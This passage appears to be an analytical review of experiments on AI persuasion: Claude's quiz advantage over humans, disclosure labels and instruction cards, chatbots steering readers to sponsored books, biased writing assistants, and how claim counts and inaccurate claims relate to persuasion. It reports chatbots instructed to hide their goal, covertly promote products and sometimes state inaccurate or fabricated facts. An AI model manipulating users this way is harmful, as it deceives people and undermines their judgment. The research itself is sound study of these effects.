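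Quiz takers' compliance with Claude began about 13 percentage points above their compliance with human persuaders and fell by about 1 point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude promoted wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their average compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall comparably. This fits the idea that people stop trusting confidence after catching a confident speaker in an error. But Claude's messages were also more repetitive than the humans', which may have made its tactics easier to notice.

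### Do maximizers explain Claude's advantage?

In an exploratory mediation analysis, Liu and colleagues looked for message features that might explain why Claude persuaded more people than humans did. They counted words and measured how positive or negative the wording was. They also used word lists to measure how often persuaders wrote maximizers, boosters and hedges.

The table shows the results from a single model that includes all five features. The last column gives estimates of how many points of Claude's advantage passed through each feature, with standard errors in brackets.

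| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Points of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 622 more | 4.8 (3.1) |
| Maximizers | 0.15 more per 100 words | 1.4 (0.5) |
| Boosters | 0.46 fewer per 100 words | 0.3 (0.4) |
| Hedges | 0.60 fewer per 100 words | −0.2 (0.4) |
| Positive wording | No detectable difference | −0.2 (0.2) |

Only the estimate for maximizers is statistically significant. It is 1.41 points in the model with all five features and 1.53 points (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 2.77) when maximizers are the only mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may be related to its willingness to make extremely confident claims.

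However, statistical significance is a poor guide to importance here. Claude's total advantage in the five-feature model was 7.9 points, and maximizers account for just under a fifth of it. The estimate for length is more than three times as large, but very imprecise. Claude averaged 70 words per question and humans 14, and a gap this large makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of the other differences between the two groups.

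The difference in maximizers was also tiny. Claude wrote about 700 words over ten questions, so an extra 0.15 maximizers per 100 words comes to about one additional "totally" or "completely" in the entire quiz. The 1.53-point estimate is the product of two numbers:

0.15 more maximizers per 100 words × 10.4 points of compliance per maximizer = about 1.5 points

If the 10.4 were a causal effect, adding seven maximizers to Claude's 700 words would raise compliance by more than Claude's entire advantage over humans. That is hard to believe, even if the effect would level off before the seventh. More likely, maximizers are partly a proxy for something else, a possibility Liu and colleagues also raise.

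The mix of questions may explain why maximizers and compliance rise together. Claude's compliance rate was 43 points higher when it promoted the right answer, so each additional question where it did so would raise a quiz taker's overall rate by about 4 points. The number of such questions varied by chance from person to person. If persuaders also used more maximizers when promoting right answers, maximizers and compliance would rise together even if maximizers persuaded nobody. The mediation models, as the researchers describe them, don't adjust for the mix of questions.

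Agreement may also produce emphatic language. In one of the published conversations, Claude says the answer is definitely *The Scream*, the quiz taker replies "Absolutely The Scream, yes", and Claude repeats that it is definitely *The Scream*. A persuader who matches the other person's enthusiasm will sound more certain with people who already agree.

The word lists are crude as well. The maximizer list has eight words: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". It leaves out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published conversations and which the researchers give as an example of a maximizer. The hedge list includes "doubt", so a program that matches single words would count "no doubt" as a hedge. The booster list includes "right" and "so", and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these common words make it less reliable.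 The null results for hedges and boosters may therefore be due to poor measurement.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 produced a similar estimate for maximizers, 1.61 points. But DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude and was less persuasive overall, and its compliance rate did not differ significantly from the humans'. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment. The second estimate is therefore only partly independent of the first, and participants were not randomly assigned between DeepSeek and the human persuaders.

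### The opposite pattern in political conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, from online crowd workers to champion debaters, in conversations about British policy. The AI was also more persuasive than people in this study, but it used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges. Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce its advantage, so the researchers conclude that these markers of conviction did not account for it.

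The two studies disagree less than they seem to. For maximizers to explain an AI's advantage, the AI must use more of them than people do, and they must make messages more persuasive. The political study contradicts only the first condition. If maximizers do persuade people but the AI uses fewer of them, adjusting for maximizers would make its advantage larger. A finding that adjustment "did not reduce" the advantage is therefore compatible with maximizers being persuasive, and also with their having no effect.

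So the political study is good evidence that AI doesn't need absolutist language to out-persuade people. It leaves open whether such language would help.

### Why the results might differ

The difference in how often the AI used maximizers probably comes largely from the models and their prompts. Liu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write quickly and casually, be very concise and adapt to its partner's tone. Hackenburg and colleagues told later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade people with information. "Totally" suits a casual chat better than a list of evidence. The models also differ, as the comparison between Claude and DeepSeek shows. The human persuaders were different too, and a debater arguing for a policy may use more emphatic language than a crowd worker typing 14 words about a painting.

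The persuasive effect of maximizers may depend on whether people are answering a quiz question or judging a policy. Someone who has never heard of Munch can reasonably take a confident answer as a sign that the other person knows. A partner's total conviction is much weaker evidence about whether a policy is fair, since people on both sides of political arguments are often totally convinced. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it, because each used only one kind of question.

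In the political conversations, the AI averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. One "absolutely" is more noticeable in a short message, while a long message gives readers more facts to weigh. Whether the AI uses fewer maximizers can also depend on whether they are counted per word or per message. If it used them at half the debaters' rate per word, it would still use more than twice as many per message. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, which suggests that the advantage did not come from a more convincing tone. However, the restriction also reduced the number of claims and may have changed the tone.

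Persuaders in both studies chose their own words, so wording, the proposed mediator, was not randomized. The apparent effect of maximizers in the quiz may therefore be spurious, in which case there is no effect on listeners to explain. Adjusting for word counts in the political study has the same weakness.

Wu and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the three that randomized confidence. Hedging reduced persuasion, while definitive wording did no better than plain wording. In the quiz analysis, by contrast, maximizers were linked to compliance and hedges had no detectable link. The two studies looked at different wording, since "undoubtedly" isn't on the maximizer list and "I'm not sure" is a much stronger hedge than "maybe". But a randomized experiment deserves more weight than a correlation between word counts and compliance. Most likely, sounding unsure makes a speaker somewhat less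 persuasive, and definitive wording adds little or nothing to a plain statement.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by changing how confident messages sound before the listener sees them. They would randomly assign each conversation a hedged, plain or absolutist style. A human or AI persuader would write each message as usual, and a separate model would then rewrite it in the assigned style, even if that style was plain, without changing its facts or length. The absolutist version would use words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" but not "always", which changes the claim.

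Half the conversations would be about quiz questions and half about policies. The researchers would limit messages to about 50 words in some conversations and allow 300 in others. Participants would rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after every conversation, so that the results for quizzes and policies were comparable. Raters would check that the absolutist versions sounded more certain but made the same claims and gave the same reasons.

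A small experiment could test the effect suggested by the quiz analysis. If one more maximizer per 100 words raises compliance by 10.4 points, and compliance has a standard deviation of 20 points, as it did in the quiz, an experiment with 116 quiz takers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A clear null result would show that the quiz result was due to something else that varied along with maximizers. Detecting an effect of 1.5 points with the same probability would take about 5,600 people.

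Testing whether maximizers explain part of AI's advantage over humans is harder. Researchers would have to compare that advantage in ordinary conversations with its size when AI and human messages contain maximizers at the same rate. They would need about 22,300 people to detect a reduction of 1.5 points.

The experiment could also test whether people follow confident wording because it predicts accuracy or because it sounds certain. In one version of the quiz, the AI would say "definitely" only when promoting the right answer, and in another it would use the word at random. Everyone would see the correct answer after each question. If people learned to follow "definitely" in the first version and ignore it in the second, they would be using confidence as evidence. If they kept following it in both, the word itself would be influencing them.

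## Experiments on priming: what people are told or shown before the argument

Researchers can change what listeners expect instead of changing the message. In a typical experiment, everyone talks with the same language model under the same instructions, but the researchers tell some people that their partner is an AI and others that it is a person. If one group changes its mind more, it can't be because the model started with better arguments for that group, since its instructions were the same for both.

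The conversations can still drift apart, because the model answers what people write. Suppose people object more when they think they are talking to a person. The model then spends its turns on rebuttals, and by the third turn the two groups are reading different arguments. To put this in symbols, let Y(e, c) be average opinion when people have expectation e and read conversation c, and let C(e) be the conversation that this expectation leads to. The experiment measures

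Y(AI, C(AI)) − Y(human, C(human)),

but the effect of the expectation alone is Y(AI, c) − Y(human, c), with the same conversation in both terms. Researchers could estimate the second quantity by measuring opinion after the model's first message, before anyone has replied. They could also show recorded conversations to new readers under one label or the other, although reading someone else's argument is different from having one.

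### Telling people that their partner is an AI or a person

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and a co-author published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

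In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed position. According to Tomaino, people see little point in arguing with such a partner, and become more open to its view because they aren't defending their own. Random assignment supports the claim that the label affected both how much people argued and what they thought, but it doesn't establish that they changed their minds because they argued less. People who find a chatbot convincing also have less to object to. Tomaino's account doesn't include sample sizes or effect sizes, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people have strong views about.

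Lu and Tormala, whose work Stanford (2025) describes, likewise found that people were more receptive to an opposing message when it came from an AI, though people can be willing to hear the other side without agreeing with it.

For *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. All participants talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to ChatGPT, some that they were talking to an expert, and the rest that they were talking to a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their belief under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. Certainty fell significantly more under the expert label than under the fellow-respondent label, but the difference between the ChatGPT and fellow-respondent labels was not significant.

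In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with GPT-4o, which was labelled either "AI" or "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other beliefs that experts reject. Neither the label nor a more human-like tone made a significant difference. People who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but the researchers detected no change in how they argued.

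Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that leaves out label and tone, meaning it predicted the data that much better than a fuller model did. The fuller model had six extra terms, counting interactions, so the factor is about nine per term, which is respectable but much less striking. The range of label effects that fit the data is more informative. The difference between the two kinds of belief had a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and a comparison of the same people by label should be about as precise. Together with the reported p-values, all above 0.25, this makes a label effect of more than about 4 points unlikely.

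Some of these participants didn't believe the label. In the expert group, 45% later wrote something that implied a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautions that the source of a message may still matter in other settings.

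The choice of an AI or human label did matter in an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. They predicted that the AI label would reduce belief more, but the human label did. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire department, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

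That estimate has a serious weakness. The researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human. They made no similar exclusions from the AI-label group. The roughly 180 people who remained in the human-label group lowered their belief by about 13 points on average. If the excluded people had not changed their belief at all, the full group's average would have been just under 9 points, against 7 in the AI-label group. The excluded people were similar to the rest in starting beliefs, age and education, but people who accept a cover story may also accept other things they are told.

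| Experiment | Topic | Who the human was supposed to be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Another participant | AI label more persuasive |
| *Artificial Influence?* | False or unsupported beliefs | Fellow respondent who disagreed | No significant advantage for the ChatGPT label |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other rejected beliefs | "Expert" | No detectable difference |
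| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Communication student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label more persuasive |

"Human" means something different in each row. A fellow respondent who disagrees is an opponent, an expert has knowledge, and a student practising difficult conversations may seem to have no stake. The labels therefore change beliefs about the partner's competence and motives as well as about whether the partner is a machine. Perhaps people trust an AI about as much as an expert, more than an opponent and less than a neutral human. That would fit three of the results but not *Artificial Influence?*, where the expert label was significantly more persuasive than the opponent label but the ChatGPT label was not. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, people saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral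 changed their beliefs more. However, the researchers measured neutrality after the conversation, so being convinced may have led people to rate their partner as more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two other explanations: people have become warier of chatbots, and they care more about health than about the topics in earlier work. The second fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, in which the source matters less when the issue affects the listener. They respond that people who care about being right may use the source as extra information rather than as a shortcut.

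A better experiment would separately vary the partner's role and whether it was described as human or AI. Researchers would tell people they were talking to a human expert, an AI expert system, a human with an opposing view or an AI instructed to oppose them. If role mattered more than whether the partner was described as human or AI, that could explain some of the disagreement between these studies.

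### Revealing the model's purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this requirement would protect people from persuasion. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that used the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which that experiment had found relatively strong effects.

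One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label plus a card with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot's server had no record of who had seen what, so the model could adapt to the disclosure only through people's replies.

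Opinion moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full card. The label did not reduce persuasion, which is unsurprising because 98–99% of people in every group realized they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The card reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the card said they had counterargued more, and they rated the chatbot as colder and the conversation as more manipulative.

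Two groups faced the same chatbot, with the same instruction to use facts, and one moved half as far as the other. Both shifts could be rational, because learning that a speaker is an advocate is a good reason to give its facts less weight. Suppose four in five of the relevant facts favour a good policy, but only two in five favour a bad one. A speaker who picks five facts at random will pick five favourable ones with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if the policy is good, and 0.4⁵, or about 1%, if it is bad. Hearing five favourable facts from this speaker is strong evidence for the policy, since that is 32 times as likely if the policy is good. An advocate will find five favourable facts either way, so hearing only favourable facts from one is almost no evidence that the policy is good, although each fact may still be worth knowing.

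The card gave people no reason for or against the policy, but it did give them a reason to treat the chatbot's case as one-sided, so it was more than a prime in the strict sense. The experiment also can't show which part of the card mattered. The order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal did, and some may have taken the card as a hint that the researchers expected them to resist.

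An accusation of bias can also weaken a sound case. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus among academic economists, with instructions to stay truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

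Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this.

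DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. After the strongest warning, people wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot. This resembles the counterarguing that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported. Because they argued more, the warned group probably read more rebuttals than the others. The warning still lowered persuasion, but if the conversations had been identical, its effect could have been larger or smaller than 28%.

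### A "Sponsored" label that made little difference

Disclosure did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, after secretly designating a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people picked one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to steer people towards these books, 61.2% picked one. When the researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked those products "Sponsored", 55.5% still did.

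The 5.7-point difference is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. The table compares the disclosures, with results for the books in percentage points above chance.

| What people learned beforehand | Effect without it | Effect with it | Share lost |
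|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is an AI | 12.6 of 100 | 13.1 of 100 | None |
| The chatbot's goal and instructions | 12.6 of 100 | 6.3 of 100 | 50% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 1.20 of 4 | 0.86 of 4 | 28% |
| The chatbot promotes sponsored books | 41.2 | 35.5 | 14% (not significant) |

The figures for the two political experiments are changes in opinion from before to after the chat, not comparisons with a group that had no persuasive conversation. If opinion on the British policies would have risen by 2 points without persuasion, the card removed 59% of the persuasive effect rather than 50%. The "Sponsored" label could have removed as much as 30% of the chatbot's effect on book choice, so it may have worked about as well as the partisan warning, but it very probably worked less well than the card.

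Shoppers may have had less reason to resist. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the rest on average, and a reader who wants a crime novel loses little by taking the one the chatbot praises. She also has no earlier opinion to defend. Someone who opposes a policy does, and learning that the chatbot was instructed to argue for it also gives them a reason to distrust its evidence.

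The shoppers also seem not to have connected the warning with what the chatbot was doing. Salvi and colleagues asked them afterwards whether the system had favoured any products, and which. Each person's score was the share of the products they named that really had sponsors, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% without the warning and only 35.1% with it. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and let people exchange their book for a dollar. This should have affected warned shoppers less if they had fully taken in the warning. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, and the drop was as large with the warning as without it.

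Researchers could test this by showing shoppers the chatbot's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. If far fewer then chose sponsored books, the "Sponsored" label had been too vague. If about 55% still chose them, people probably don't mind promotion when the product suits them.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A model can also influence people without openly arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, others had one that suggested text against it, and a control group wrote without help. The assistant affected what people wrote, and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned towards the view in its suggestions.

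Nobody presented an argument to these writers, but the assistant's suggestions could still contain reasons. Someone who accepts "social media helps families stay in touch" has read an argument for social media. So in two later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared a biased assistant with similar suggestions shown as ordinary text. The assistant had more influence, so reading the reasons doesn't explain the whole effect. People may be persuading themselves as they write, or they may assume that a sentence they accepted reflects what they think.

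Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. This fits the shopping result better than the political ones. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase has no opponent to argue with, so even if she knows about the bias, she may not notice when she should resist.

### Emotional and subtle primes

All the labels and warnings above are open statements about the speaker, and people can consider their implications. In psychology, "priming" often means something subtler, such as a word or picture that influences people without their noticing the connection. Some of these effects are reliable, such as people recognizing "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", but effects on behaviour and political opinion have been much less so.

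In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of stopwatches and found no slowing. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it. The *Many Labs* project (2014) retested thirteen psychological effects with more than 6,000 people. Ten held up, but it found no support for claims that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative or that reminders of money make them more favourable to the existing social system.

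These failures are a reason not to assume that a sad film clip, a frightening picture, background music or a mood left over from an earlier conversation would make a chatbot's argument more persuasive. There seems to be little or no direct evidence on any of these. The emotional rewrites in earlier experiments didn't test such effects, because they put the emotion inside the argument, where it may bear on the conclusion. The failures don't cast doubt on the experiments on disclosure, which used open information, preregistered plans and hundreds of people per group.

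Researchers could test this directly by showing people a frightening or neutral clip on an unrelated subject, then giving everyone the same written argument from a model. A second part would use a live chat, to see whether frightened people also reply differently. The researchers would have to check that the fear lasted until people read the argument, and that the clip had not changed what they believed about the topic. Under the assumptions used earlier for the factorial experiment, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 3,100 people in each part. Small experiments on emotional primes would mostly miss an effect of that size, and those that found one would tend to exaggerate it.

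## Counting claims, and whether more claims mean better reasoning

The experiments described so far change something, such as the model's prompt, the tone of a text or what people hear about the speaker. Researchers can also count the factual claims in finished conversations and check whether more claims go with larger changes in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *Levers*, their comparison of eight prompts, and again in later experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders. Both times, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. Unless the claims worked as reasons, though, this isn't evidence that good reasoning persuades people.

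### How a model counts and checks claims

In *Levers*, GPT-4o read 668,823 messages from the persuading models and listed the fact-checkable claims in them. It found 466,769, about seven for every ten messages. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then looked up each claim and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, giving a short justification and links to any sources it used. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

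To test the procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the fact-checkers' counts. The correlation for accuracy ratings was 0.84.

These are good results, but a high correlation doesn't mean the counts match. If GPT-4o had found twice as many claims as the humans in every message, the correlation would still have been 1. The researchers also picked messages whose counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. Typical messages average less than one claim, so the correlation for those might be lower. All 198 messages came from the older version of GPT-4o, which made fewer claims and fewer errors than the most persuasive models.

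Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with a measure that doesn't depend on GPT-4o, asking how strongly participants agreed that they had learned a lot. The results hardly changed, so a counting error is unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, people may also say they learned a lot because the conversation changed their minds.

Even a perfect count of claims would not measure argument quality. In the earlier speed-limit example, trivia about the city's streets would raise the count without supporting a lower limit. "A child's safety matters more than a driver's convenience" contains no checkable claim, but many people would accept it as a reason for lowering the limit.

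### What it means to explain 44% of the variation

Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its confidence interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. The information prompt probably has a large influence on these figures, since the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under it and fewer than 10 under the others.

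Hackenburg and colleagues then analysed all their randomized conditions, which combined different models, prompts, training methods and amounts of information about the participant. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition and compared three regressions of people's final opinions. One used only each person's starting opinion and which study they were in. Another added the predicted number of claims. The last also added the best available prediction of how much each condition would change opinion, which sets an upper limit on what any feature of the conditions could explain. If R² is the share of the variation in final opinions that a regression accounts for, the comparison amounts to

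share explained by claims = (R² with claims − R² without) / (upper limit − R² without).

With invented values of 0.611, 0.600 and 0.625, the share is (0.611 − 0.600) / (0.625 − 0.600) = 0.011 / 0.025, or 44%. Hackenburg and colleagues report that same share for all conditions, and 75% for models that companies had trained for general use, such as GPT-4.5.

The 44% refers to differences between conditions, so it doesn't mean that claims caused 44% of the persuasion. If every condition had contained ten claims, the figure would have been zero, even if those claims had caused all of the persuasion.

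The figure of 0.30 points per claim isn't causal either, because the researchers randomized the conditions, which can change more than the number of claims. In one training method, a second model predicted at each turn which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Unless each claim persuades people far more when a conversation contains few of them, most of the gain came from something else. The second model may have picked replies with better arguments or a more appealing tone.

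### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the three on political opinion, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders always had the information prompt, and conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

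All the human persuaders could earn bonuses for doing well, and most had practised or prepared:

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Worked for a fundraising firm and saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | 7.2 |
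| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions, who helped choose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Information prompt | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion. It also showed them what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase (implying a rise from about 3 to 4.6). Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

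In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the speed and message length of some of the AI persuaders. The AI normally replied in under a second and wrote 294 words per message, while the constrained version took 92 seconds and wrote 55 words. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'. If the first half of the messages had averaged 60 words and the goal was 51, the target for the rest would drop to 42.

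The constraint reduced the number of claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), to the same level as that of the coached debaters. People rated the constrained AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker on a 0–100 scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by the same amount. They felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less, but found their partner 7.5 points more human.

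Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the constraint mainly removed information and did less to reduce warmth or rapport. The ratings fit this inference but are weak evidence for it, because people who changed their minds less may rate the arguments as weaker for that reason, whatever caused the smaller change.

### Points per doubling

An extra claim probably matters less in a conversation that already has thirty than in one that has three. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore put claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. The constraint reduced claims roughly threefold, which is about 1.6 halvings. If the missing claims caused the entire loss of persuasion, each doubling would be worth

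4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points.

But the constraint changed several things at once, so this slope doesn't isolate a causal effect. It also cut message length by about four-fifths and made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. The wait may have bored them or given them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's usual long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to argue back.

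Shorter messages also leave less room for explanation. The constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns of 55 words, or about 350 words per conversation, while the unconstrained AI averaged 6.5 turns of 294 words, or about 1,900. The constrained AI made one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unconstrained AI. The unconstrained AI may have used some of the extra words to explain why a fact supports the policy, which is reasoning that a count of claims leaves out.

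The tie with the debaters is also hard to explain if every doubling of claims adds 2.6 points. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made 4.6, so the AI should have been about 3.6 points more persuasive. The estimated difference was 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had other strengths. Or length and speed may account for part of the constrained AI's loss of persuasiveness, in which case a doubling adds less than 2.6 points. The unconstrained AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters (three doublings) and beat them by 4.1 points in that experiment, or about 1.4 points per doubling.

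Even so, persuasive effect correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of claims across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an expert on AI and society, calls it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. In these experiments, however, the human groups that made more claims were also more persuasive, and the fit was as close among them as across all 13 groups.

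When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which counts against length as the explanation. After they adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the analysis excluded the constrained AI and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the number of claims could account for most of the AI's advantage. But the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned, so these adjustments have the same weakness as a mediation analysis. Randomly assigning length, delay and number of claims independently would avoid it.

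### Do the claims have to be true?

People who weigh evidence well should give false claims less weight than true ones if they can tell them apart, but participants in the expert-human experiments mostly could not. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Noisy measurement can't explain a correlation that low, because even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.1.

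The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of claims matters whether or not they are accurate. However, the comparison rests on only 13 groups, and the accurate count also depends on a fact-check, which can go wrong. If the checker tended to give low scores to true claims that are hard to find online, and some models made more of these than others, the accurate count would predict persuasion less well even if only true claims persuaded anyone. The more telling result is that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion, and also with people's sense of having learned a lot.

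*Levers* gives a more mixed picture. The table shows how four models changed between the other seven prompts and the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older GPT-4o | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Newer GPT-4o | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

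The information prompt lowered accuracy in every model, and by more in the two most persuasive ones than in the older GPT-4o. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate, with and without the prompt, gives a rough estimate of how many of the additional claims were accurate. The share was about five in six for the older GPT-4o, two in three for GPT-4.5, just over half for the newer GPT-4o and little more than a quarter for Grok-3. Models asked for more facts than they can reliably supply seem to add inaccurate ones.

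Grok-3's results are evidence against the view that only the number of claims matters. Under the information prompt, it made 13 more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 but was 3.7 points less persuasive, a gap about three times its standard error. Both models made about 16 accurate claims, so they should have been about equally persuasive if only accurate claims persuaded people. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the gap either, and Grok-3 may have argued less well.

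Greater accuracy doesn't always come with less persuasion. Among open-source models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate and more persuasive. Training such models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no detectable change in persuasion.

False claims don't seem to have a special advantage. As mentioned earlier, telling Llama to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, although it barely changed the model's accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated, across all their conditions,

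opinion change = *a* × total claims + *b* × inaccurate claims (plus a constant).

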